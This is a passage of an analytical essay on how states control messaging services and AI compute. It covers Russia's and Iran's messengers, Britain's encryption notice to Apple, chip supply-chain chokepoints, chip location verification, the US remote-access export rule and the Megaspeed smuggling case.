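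The fraud argument is strongest for the call restrictions, which were narrow and did not affect text messages. It gets weaker with each later step. A government mainly concerned about scams would not need to put school chats and residents' groups on a service whose messages the FSB can obtain. The surveillance objection therefore seems stronger to me than the official case, though the threat of sabotage is real.

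### Iran's domestic messengers

Iran blocked Telegram years before Russia throttled it, and most of the app's Iranian users reach it through VPNs. Iranian alternatives include Bale, Rubika and the school platform Shad. Priyanka and colleagues cite reports that Bale and Rubika lack meaningful end-to-end encryption and route the links users click through the companies' servers, where the state can monitor them.

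While Russia made foreign messengers worse one at a time, Iran could close its whole internet gateway and leave domestic apps running. In *Internet shutdown pushes Iranians onto distrusted domestic apps*, Heidarkhani (2026) collected complaints from people who had to rely on these apps during the wartime blackout. One said a picture took an hour to upload to Rubika, and another alleged that the app looks through users' photo galleries. A mother said that only the teacher could speak during lessons on Shad, and that her child had to wait until five in the afternoon to ask a question. People sent these complaints to an opposition broadcaster, so they may not be typical, and nobody has tested the gallery claim.

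The operators of these apps also control what people may publish on them. A woman told Iran International that after two months without work, she paid to advertise her goods on a domestic app. She said the operator then rejected the advertisement, partly because her elbow was visible in the video.

Some Iranian officials distrust foreign messaging services for security reasons. Radio Farda reported that the communications minister denied in September 2026 that WhatsApp had played a role in the killing of Iranian commanders.

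### Britain's notice to Apple

Britain tried to get access to messaging services without blocking them. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the technical means to carry out surveillance warrants. The company generally may not disclose that the notice exists.

In January 2025, the Home Office gave Apple such a notice, and the Washington Post soon reported it. The dispute centred on Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos, notes and other files. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, a later ruling described a broader order covering all iCloud users worldwide. The tribunal was working from "assumed facts", which let it discuss the case in public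 without confirming that the notice existed.

Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new British users in February 2025. It says it has "never built a backdoor or master key" and never will. But IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that without the feature, Apple holds the keys to users' backups and can respond to valid legal requests. Apple protected customers in other countries by withdrawing the feature instead of weakening it, but this gave the British government much of the access it wanted in Britain.

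The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an independent court for surveillance complaints, can review a notice. Apple complained to it in 2025, as did the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, along with two individuals. The government wanted to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret. According to the tribunal's April 2025 judgment, ten media organisations, including the BBC, and five members of the US Congress made submissions against this. The tribunal refused to hide the parties' names or the subject of the case.

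Pressure from Washington narrowed the notice before any judge ruled on whether it was lawful. President Donald Trump compared it to something one hears about with China, and his intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, said it could undermine Americans' privacy. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that by early October 2025 the Home Office had replaced the worldwide order with one limited to British users, and that on October 6 the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed.

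Apple filed a second complaint in July 2026, against the British-only notice. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, it makes five arguments:

- The government may not order interception outside the United Kingdom.
- The Act does not let it dictate which security features a company offers.
- It did not consult Apple properly before issuing the notice.
- The order interferes disproportionately with human rights.
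- The government treats Apple worse than other technology companies.

The Home Office still refused to confirm that the notice existed. The information regulator had accepted that position in February 2026, when it decided a freedom-of-information request (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). On November 19 the tribunal rejected it, ruling that the government had not shown that confirming the notice would damage national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). The three judges had held part of the hearing without the campaign groups and part without the groups or Apple, while a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for the absent parties' interests. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice.

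The British government has a better claim than Russia to be pursuing criminals, because the notice doesn't allow bulk surveillance. Police and intelligence agencies would still need a warrant for particular people, organisations or premises, although a "thematic" warrant can cover many of them in a single investigation. In Russia, by contrast, SORM gives the FSB data on demand.

Those safeguards restrict who may ask Apple for data, but they don't make the backups harder to steal. Once Apple holds the keys, a hacker or a dishonest employee who obtains them can read the files without a warrant. Proton, which sells encrypted services and so has a commercial interest in the outcome, makes this argument in TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*. While the details of the notice remain secret, it is hard to judge how much more crime the police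 could solve with the access.

The tribunal expects to decide in 2027 whether the notice is lawful, and will separately consider how much of the notice to publish. For now the notice stands and Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable to British users, but iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted.

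## Where can a state intervene between an AI chip and a model's answer?

The Home Office only had to put pressure on Apple to get at British iCloud backups. An AI model's answer depends on a longer chain of companies, from the chip's designer to the maker of the app on the user's phone. A government can intervene at ten stages in this chain. Few companies operate at the early stages, but measures there take months or years to affect users. At the later stages, a company can cut off a user in seconds, but the user may be able to switch to another supplier.

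### From the chip to the app

Chip design and fabrication are the most concentrated stages. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. These figures are several years old and may have changed. ASML's position has probably changed least, since its machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

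Shipment is much less concentrated. Avellar and Grunewald explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that customers buy from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through distributors. There are only a few major distributors, but they usually sell through small resellers all over the world.

Most of the chips end up in data centres. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A government can refuse such a site a permit or a grid connection. The owner of the building may also be liable for what its tenants install. According to an advisory on Mondaq, US export law can apply even to a foreign company that only hosts other people's servers.

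Many AI developers rent their compute through a cloud account. A few giants dominate this market, but there are also many "neoclouds", firms that buy chips to lease them out. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* describes a broker who found AI servers running in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. A regulator would find it hard to list every supplier like that. But compute is so scarce that big providers now demand multiyear contracts, often with up to 30% paid in advance, so a customer who loses an account may struggle to replace it.

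The other five stages are software and the services built on it. A developer that keeps its weights private also controls the serving software and the API, and it decides which cloud marketplaces may resell the model. If it publishes the weights, other firms can offer their own APIs for the model.

The times in the table are rough estimates, counted from when the operator receives the order.

| Stage | Who operates it | What a government can do | How soon it affects users | How people get round it |
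| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia and a few rivals | Restrict sales, require tracking | Months | Smuggled or domestic chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Restrict orders or machines | Months to years | Older machines, less efficiently |
| Shipment | Server builders, distributors, resellers | Require licences, inspect | Months | Shell companies, false labels |
| Data centre and power | Cloud companies, developers, utilities | Refuse permits, cut the power | Years for a new site, minutes for a power cut | Sites abroad |
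| Cloud account | A few giants, many small firms | Require identity checks, order closure | Minutes to days | Front companies, other providers |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone after publication | Forbid transfer or publication | Only before publication | Theft, copying |
| Serving software | Whoever runs the model | Require filters or records | Hours to weeks | Another copy of the model |
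| API | The developer or a host | Order it to revoke keys | Seconds | Borrowed keys, VPNs |
| Reseller or cloud marketplace | Cloud companies, small resellers | Order it to drop the model | Hours to days | Another reseller |
| Application | App makers, Apple's and Google's stores | Remove or block the app | Hours to days | Websites, VPNs |

### The argument for governing compute

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that compute is easier to govern than AI's other two technical inputs, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy once they are public. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Chips, however, are physical objects, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. They argue that compute can be detected and measured, that people can be denied access to it, and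 that its supply chain is concentrated. A government could therefore see who is building large models, influence who gets the means to build them, and stop those who break the rules.

Big clusters are fairly easy to detect because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. A few such sites may be underground or inside other industrial buildings, and finding one doesn't reveal which models run there. Chips that aren't switched on are much harder to find. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local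 law firm during the inspection.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse others an account or, as a last resort, unplug the chip, but the holder may be a smuggler. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. It contrasts this with a 2025 statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. By December 3, 2026, Huang was telling senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*.

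*Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable" but its volume unknown. Nvidia has called it tiny compared with the computing capacity China already has. Controls probably delay Chinese buyers and raise the prices they pay, but don't stop them from getting the chips.

Compute is also easy to count, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, a rule covering training runs on 8,000 or more chips would, three years later, miss a developer who trained an equally capable model on 1,000. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that governments revisit their controls periodically. They also note that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it is run many times and the best answer is chosen, and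 that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute.

Efficiency gains do not seem to have made compute unimportant, though, since that should have made older chips cheaper to rent. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract instead rose 60% in the year to October 2026, four years after Nvidia introduced the chip. Delays in building data centres explain some of the increase, but it still suggests that leading developers are using their efficiency gains to do more with AI rather than to buy less hardware. The case for controlling AI through compute is weaker for smaller developers. One start-up wanted only 120 GPUs for a two-month training run, far too few to trigger a rule aimed at frontier models.

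The supply chain remains concentrated, but only a few states, chiefly the United States, can use that concentration as leverage. When they do, they give other states a reason to build their own supply. Transformer reported in 2025 that China was trying to triple its AI chip production within a year, although its chips were still far behind in quality and scale. This fits Farrell and Newman's claim that established hubs are hard to displace in the short and medium term, but it is little evidence about the long term.

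### What a cloud provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use compute providers as intermediaries, as they already use banks against money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers say about their work and cut off those who break the rules.

Cloud providers already collect much of the information a state would need to intervene. They have customers' names, payment details and internet addresses, though customers can fake much of that. They also know which chips a customer rented and for how long, which is very hard to fake because it determines the bill. They monitor power use and the traffic between machines, and some record how hard each chip is working.

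The billing data alone gives an upper limit on the size of a customer's project:

maximum operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds rented

Say a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10¹⁹ per second in total. If the law required a report on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, this customer would need at least 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. A provider that rented out the chips for one month could rule out a violation on its own machines without looking at the customer's work.

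It is harder to tell what kind of work the chips are doing. A large training run usually keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside internet. In one test, software trained on signals from individual machines told apart AI workloads of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that it would be as accurate in commercial data centres, where workloads and hardware vary more. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if each false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers could also disguise a training run, though this would probably slow it down, or split it among several providers.

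Providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code, training data or running model, because they design their services to keep these private. They can therefore easily close an account, but they cannot switch off one forbidden model without affecting the customer's other work. Confidential computing, which uses protected areas of the hardware, might eventually let customers prove specific facts about a job without revealing the rest.

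The proposal is weakest when the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company, as at Google. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover a company's internal use of its own chips, but the company would then be checking its own compliance.

### Training, serving and published weights

Cutting off the supply of chips works best against training, which can occupy tens of thousands of them for months. A developer that cannot get more chips must postpone its next model or train a smaller one, though it can keep running its existing service. Revoking an API key stops a customer's next request but does not affect the developer's ability to train models.

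Serving a model to a large audience also takes many chips. Sastry and colleagues cite Nvidia's estimate that 80 to 90% of its AI workload was serving. But a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. Export controls can therefore more easily stop a rival state from offering a model to its whole population than stop its intelligence service from running one copy.

Nobody can recall published weights. Copying them costs almost nothing, and a person who has a copy never needs to contact the developer again, so the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. Running the model on a few dozen chips would not stand out in a data centre either. A government can make new downloads harder by ordering a website to remove the files, and it can punish companies that keep using the model. Neither measure does much to stop a foreign state or criminal group that already has the files.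 Private weights can become just as hard to recall if somebody steals them.

Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulating only the use of AI would not be enough to prevent the most severe harms, so governments also need some control over development. They expect AI to have rules on sale and use as well, which are the main form of regulation in most industries. Their argument for controlling development is strong for models whose weights might leave the developer's control, but weaker for a well-guarded model that only its developer serves, since the developer can still withdraw it.

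### Checking where a chip is

Because smuggling undermines the controls, researchers have looked for ways to check a chip's location after its sale. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, favours measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message. Satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-centre walls.

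A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip uses a secret key stored in its hardware to prove its identity. Because signals travel at a limited speed, the delay sets a maximum distance:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance, since congestion or an indirect route can also delay a reply from a nearby chip.

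A fast reply proves that the key is nearby, but not that the chip is. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access could extract the key. A machine in Singapore could then reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen. An attacker who took over a landmark server could also falsify the measurements. The method cannot track a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip has to be running and connected.

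The system would be cheap for an industry of this size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. CSET also considers this the most practical approach, if inspectors physically check the leads it produces, but argues that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

Even reliable location data doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. The US Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

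The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could certainly verify the chips' location. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

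Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. Customers could already use its Fleet Intelligence tool to monitor their chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the tool to verify the chips' identity and location for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about five times as many as Amazon's cluster. In his written testimony that week, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he had come to recognise that no company could stop smuggling alone.

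### The "kill switch" dispute

Locating a chip is different from disabling it, but China raised both concerns together in 2025. On July 31, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a less advanced chip sold in China. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) says the regulator asked the company for an explanation and supporting documents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and a claim by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Those statements were a reason to ask questions, but not evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

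Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips had any of these features and argued that none should. Nvidia said a remote off switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit, in hospitals and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese buyers, but its security argument doesn't depend on that interest. The argument applies less to a location check, which doesn't need to be able to shut down the chip.

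Chinese authorities also discouraged local firms from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The United States had just reversed an effective ban on selling it. A buyer's government can therefore cut off the supply of chips too, and even the suspicion of a hidden switch gives it a reason to do so.

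The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the bill as requiring one. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence to operate before connecting. Whoever issued those licences could presumably disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence, which is close to the concern the Chinese regulator raised.

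## How does a state control who may rent AI compute?

The United States has barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips since 2022, but until November 2026 it did not clearly bar them from renting the same chips in another country. A company that rents compute can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights, without any chip entering China.

### The rental gap

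The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, regulates shipments of goods, software and technology. A data centre that rents out computing time ships none of these to the customer. BIS used to advise that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to" its regulations, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

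In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether a Malaysian firm that bought chips and rented them to a Chinese company had bought them "for" that company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as data centres there sold computing time to China. Smugglers probably took some of those chips, but Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally.

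### Earlier attempts

The Commerce Department began by proposing, in January 2024, that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It had not finalized the proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world, though eighteen allies and partners could get chips without one. For many other countries, BIS would normally approve applications up to a cap. Big cloud companies could get a single authorisation to build data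 centres worldwide if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left exporters unsure how much of the older law still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance clarifying that companies headquartered in China still needed a licence wherever they took delivery. The guidance didn't resolve how the law applied to renting compute.

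The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on renting AI compute, by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, according to Li (2026) in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Neither that bill nor the Chip Security Act, which deals with the location of chips, had become law when BIS acted on its own in November.

### Section 744.24

BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on November 16, 2026. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on November 19. As an interim final rule, it binds companies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

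The main control on renting is section 744.24, a new section of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from restricted countries. Aggregate TPP is the total processing performance of all the chips involved. The restricted countries are Macau and those under US arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

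The threshold applies to the compute the data centre provides to those companies, regardless of the size of the shipment. As worded, it means that a supplier needs a licence to provide another server to a data centre that already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, even if the new server is for a local hospital. Keeping Chinese customers therefore complicates every later purchase, which gives data centres a reason to drop them.

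BIS also reinterpreted its 2023 rule, and now claims that "for an entity" always covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the compute. This test and the new 12 million TPP threshold catch different arrangements. A small data centre that has 400 H100s and rents 300 to a Chinese company is below the threshold but fails the more-than-half test. A data centre that has 50,000 H100s and rents 1,000 to the same company passes the more-than-half test, because the company uses only 2% of the compute, but exceeds the threshold.

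The new section makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", software that only ranks or suggests products or content. A video app could use rented Nvidia chips to choose the next clip, but not to generate one. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Katten notes that this exception conflicts with the rule's introduction, under which operators serving such systems need a licence after 90 days.

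### The threshold in chips

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the threshold by that number gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent up to 757 H100s to restricted companies without reaching the threshold. For the newer B200, the limit is 333 (12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3). The TPP figures in this table come from the National Law Review.

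| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

The threshold, equivalent to 758 H100s, is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much, 26.9 million TPP a year, without a licence. The 758 chips would draw about one megawatt, based on the power use of the Amazon cluster described earlier. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than four years. A Chinese developer that stays under the limit can still serve a model or train a small one.

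Splitting an order across sites does not avoid the threshold if the sites work together. Suppose a Chinese company rents 200 H100s at each of four sites. Each site provides 3,166,400 TPP, well under the threshold, but together they provide 12,665,600. BIS adds up the sites' TPP if they are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads or copy data so that they operate as one, even if the link is purely digital. If the four sites are separate, BIS counts each on its own, but the company would find it harder to train one large model across them.

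How BIS treats several customers at one site is less clear. WilmerHale describes the threshold as counting the total access of all restricted companies, while Katten refers to compute provided to a single company. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s, the site is over the threshold on WilmerHale's reading (15,832,000 combined) but under it on Katten's (7,916,000 each).

### Checking the customer's customers

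A restricted company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore, because BIS looks at where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access for a customer outside China that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a chip seller must therefore get information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

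BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a specified export now needs a licence. The letter lets BIS act against a particular buyer without first proving what the seller knew.

### Five added countries and the UAE

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. American companies with data centres there don't need the licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the chips and everyone involved in the transaction. Section 744.24 has no such exemption, so an American operator would still have to watch how much compute it rents to Chinese customers.

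The law firm Holland & Knight calls the licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) new, while Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the rule as preserving the favourable treatment that BIS gave the country in July 2026. Both say that an exporter needs a licence unless BIS has approved the recipients in advance, and Legal 500 adds that BIS presumes it will grant the licence. The disagreement may be about drafting. If the July changes moved the UAE out of the group of countries that the older requirement covered, BIS would have had to write a new provision to keep that requirement in place.

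### How the rule reaches a foreign data centre

Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The law continues to apply after a foreign manufacturer builds the chips into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer" inside the country, even if the server never moves. An operator in Johor that imported its chips legally in 2024 would therefore need a licence before giving a Chinese company access above the threshold in 2027.

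Data centres that were already providing this much compute to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk "future export restrictions". The strongest threat is that BIS will cut off their supply of chips. That would do a lot of harm to an operator that wants to expand or replace old chips, but less to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

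The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It would not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 H100s in Virginia, for example. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have given the US government some information about such customers, but it would not have banned them.

WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate remote access. WilmerHale also points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the 90-day licences would exempt existing data centres from. If a court agreed with these objections, BIS could probably still control new shipments, which export law has always covered. Its claim to control chips already installed abroad looks weaker.

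### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, shows that even the older rules were hard to enforce. Megaspeed split from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and planned to buy $2 billion of Nvidia products, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. US officials suspected that it served Chinese customers remotely from Malaysia and Indonesia, which was not necessarily illegal at the time. They also suspected that it sent some chips on to China, which would have been illegal.

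Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* repeats a claim that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion worth of chips into China. That figure equals the planned purchases, so it may overstate how much was diverted. Megaspeed denies breaking the law, and Nvidia said it had visited the company's sites and found no evidence of diversion.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June 2025 American agents inspected the company in person, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The New York Times later reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

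Investigators also faced obstacles inside their own agency. After Nvidia's general counsel called the official in charge of export controls in the summer of 2025, BIS staff needed that official's approval before contacting Nvidia, according to anonymous sources cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*. Their superiors also told them not to mention Megaspeed in external communications. BIS says it follows the rules in all its enforcement work. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens* notes that the New York Times found no evidence that Nvidia had changed the outcome.

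The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him on November 23. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the remote-access rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing, but officials could hardly have written such a long and technical rule within a few days.

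On the day of Huang's return, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List. Companies on this list need a licence to receive controlled American goods, which BIS usually refuses. Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* reports that the data-centre company DayOne soon began ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts of capacity, enough for roughly 14,000 H100s, or about nineteen times the new threshold. DayOne had put a multibillion-dollar stock offering on hold and needed to remove its links to Megaspeed to win back investors.

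### What Singapore and Malaysia will do

The United States can blacklist a foreign company by itself, but it needs help to find out what hardware the company has in its racks. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, states that the country does not enforce other states' unilateral export controls. Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over whether it made false declarations when purchasing servers, since such declarations would break Singaporean law. *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, in The Straits Times, reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was working on a way for the Americans to do their own enforcement. He added that the United States had not supplied all the information Singapore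 asked for.

*Megaspeed*, in The New Indian Express, reports that Malaysian customs officers intercepted at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026, and that the government advised data centres to cut links with firms on the American list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres in Malaysia will also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. An inspector could compare the two figures to look for missing chips, though not to learn who rents them. If a company declares 10,000 chips but uses only enough power for 2,000, the other chips may be idle or somewhere else.

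The United States is also pressuring other governments. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations.

### Arguments over the rule

The best argument for the rule is that a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them in another country. A model trained in Johor, Malaysia, is as useful in Beijing as one trained in China. This argument is strong for large training runs, which are hard to hide from the compute provider, but weaker for smaller projects, since a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers.

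Renting gives the United States some leverage, because a cloud provider can close an account in minutes, whereas nobody can switch off a smuggled chip. The United States would lose that leverage if Chinese companies moved to other hardware. A licence requirement with strict reporting could preserve some of it. BIS allows for this by reviewing applications case by case, but it has not explained which ones it will approve.

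The rule also puts a burden on companies in friendly countries. A European data centre with ordinary customers can keep buying American chips, but it has to investigate who owns those customers, and Katten advises the data centre's lenders to check too. In Malaysia, a local cloud company needs a licence to import chips that an American competitor operating there can import without one. According to Holland & Knight, chip designers in Israel may face immediate disruption because another part of the rule restricts shipments by the factories that make their chips, unless BIS has approved the designer.

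The ownership checks depend heavily on what companies say about themselves. Nvidia had described Megaspeed as wholly owned and operated from outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. MSFusion, one of the firms Washington later blacklisted, belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands and denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed. Yet company records show it shares a director, a company secretary and a registered address with Speedmatrix. The rule covers control as well as ownership, but a supplier that asked only for a list of shareholders could miss that connection.

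### Beijing's limits and Chinese chips

Chinese companies also face pressure from their own government not to buy American chips. Chinese regulators discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 in August 2025 and, according to press reports that September, told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November 2025 news agencies reported that Beijing had barred foreign AI chips from data centres built with state money.

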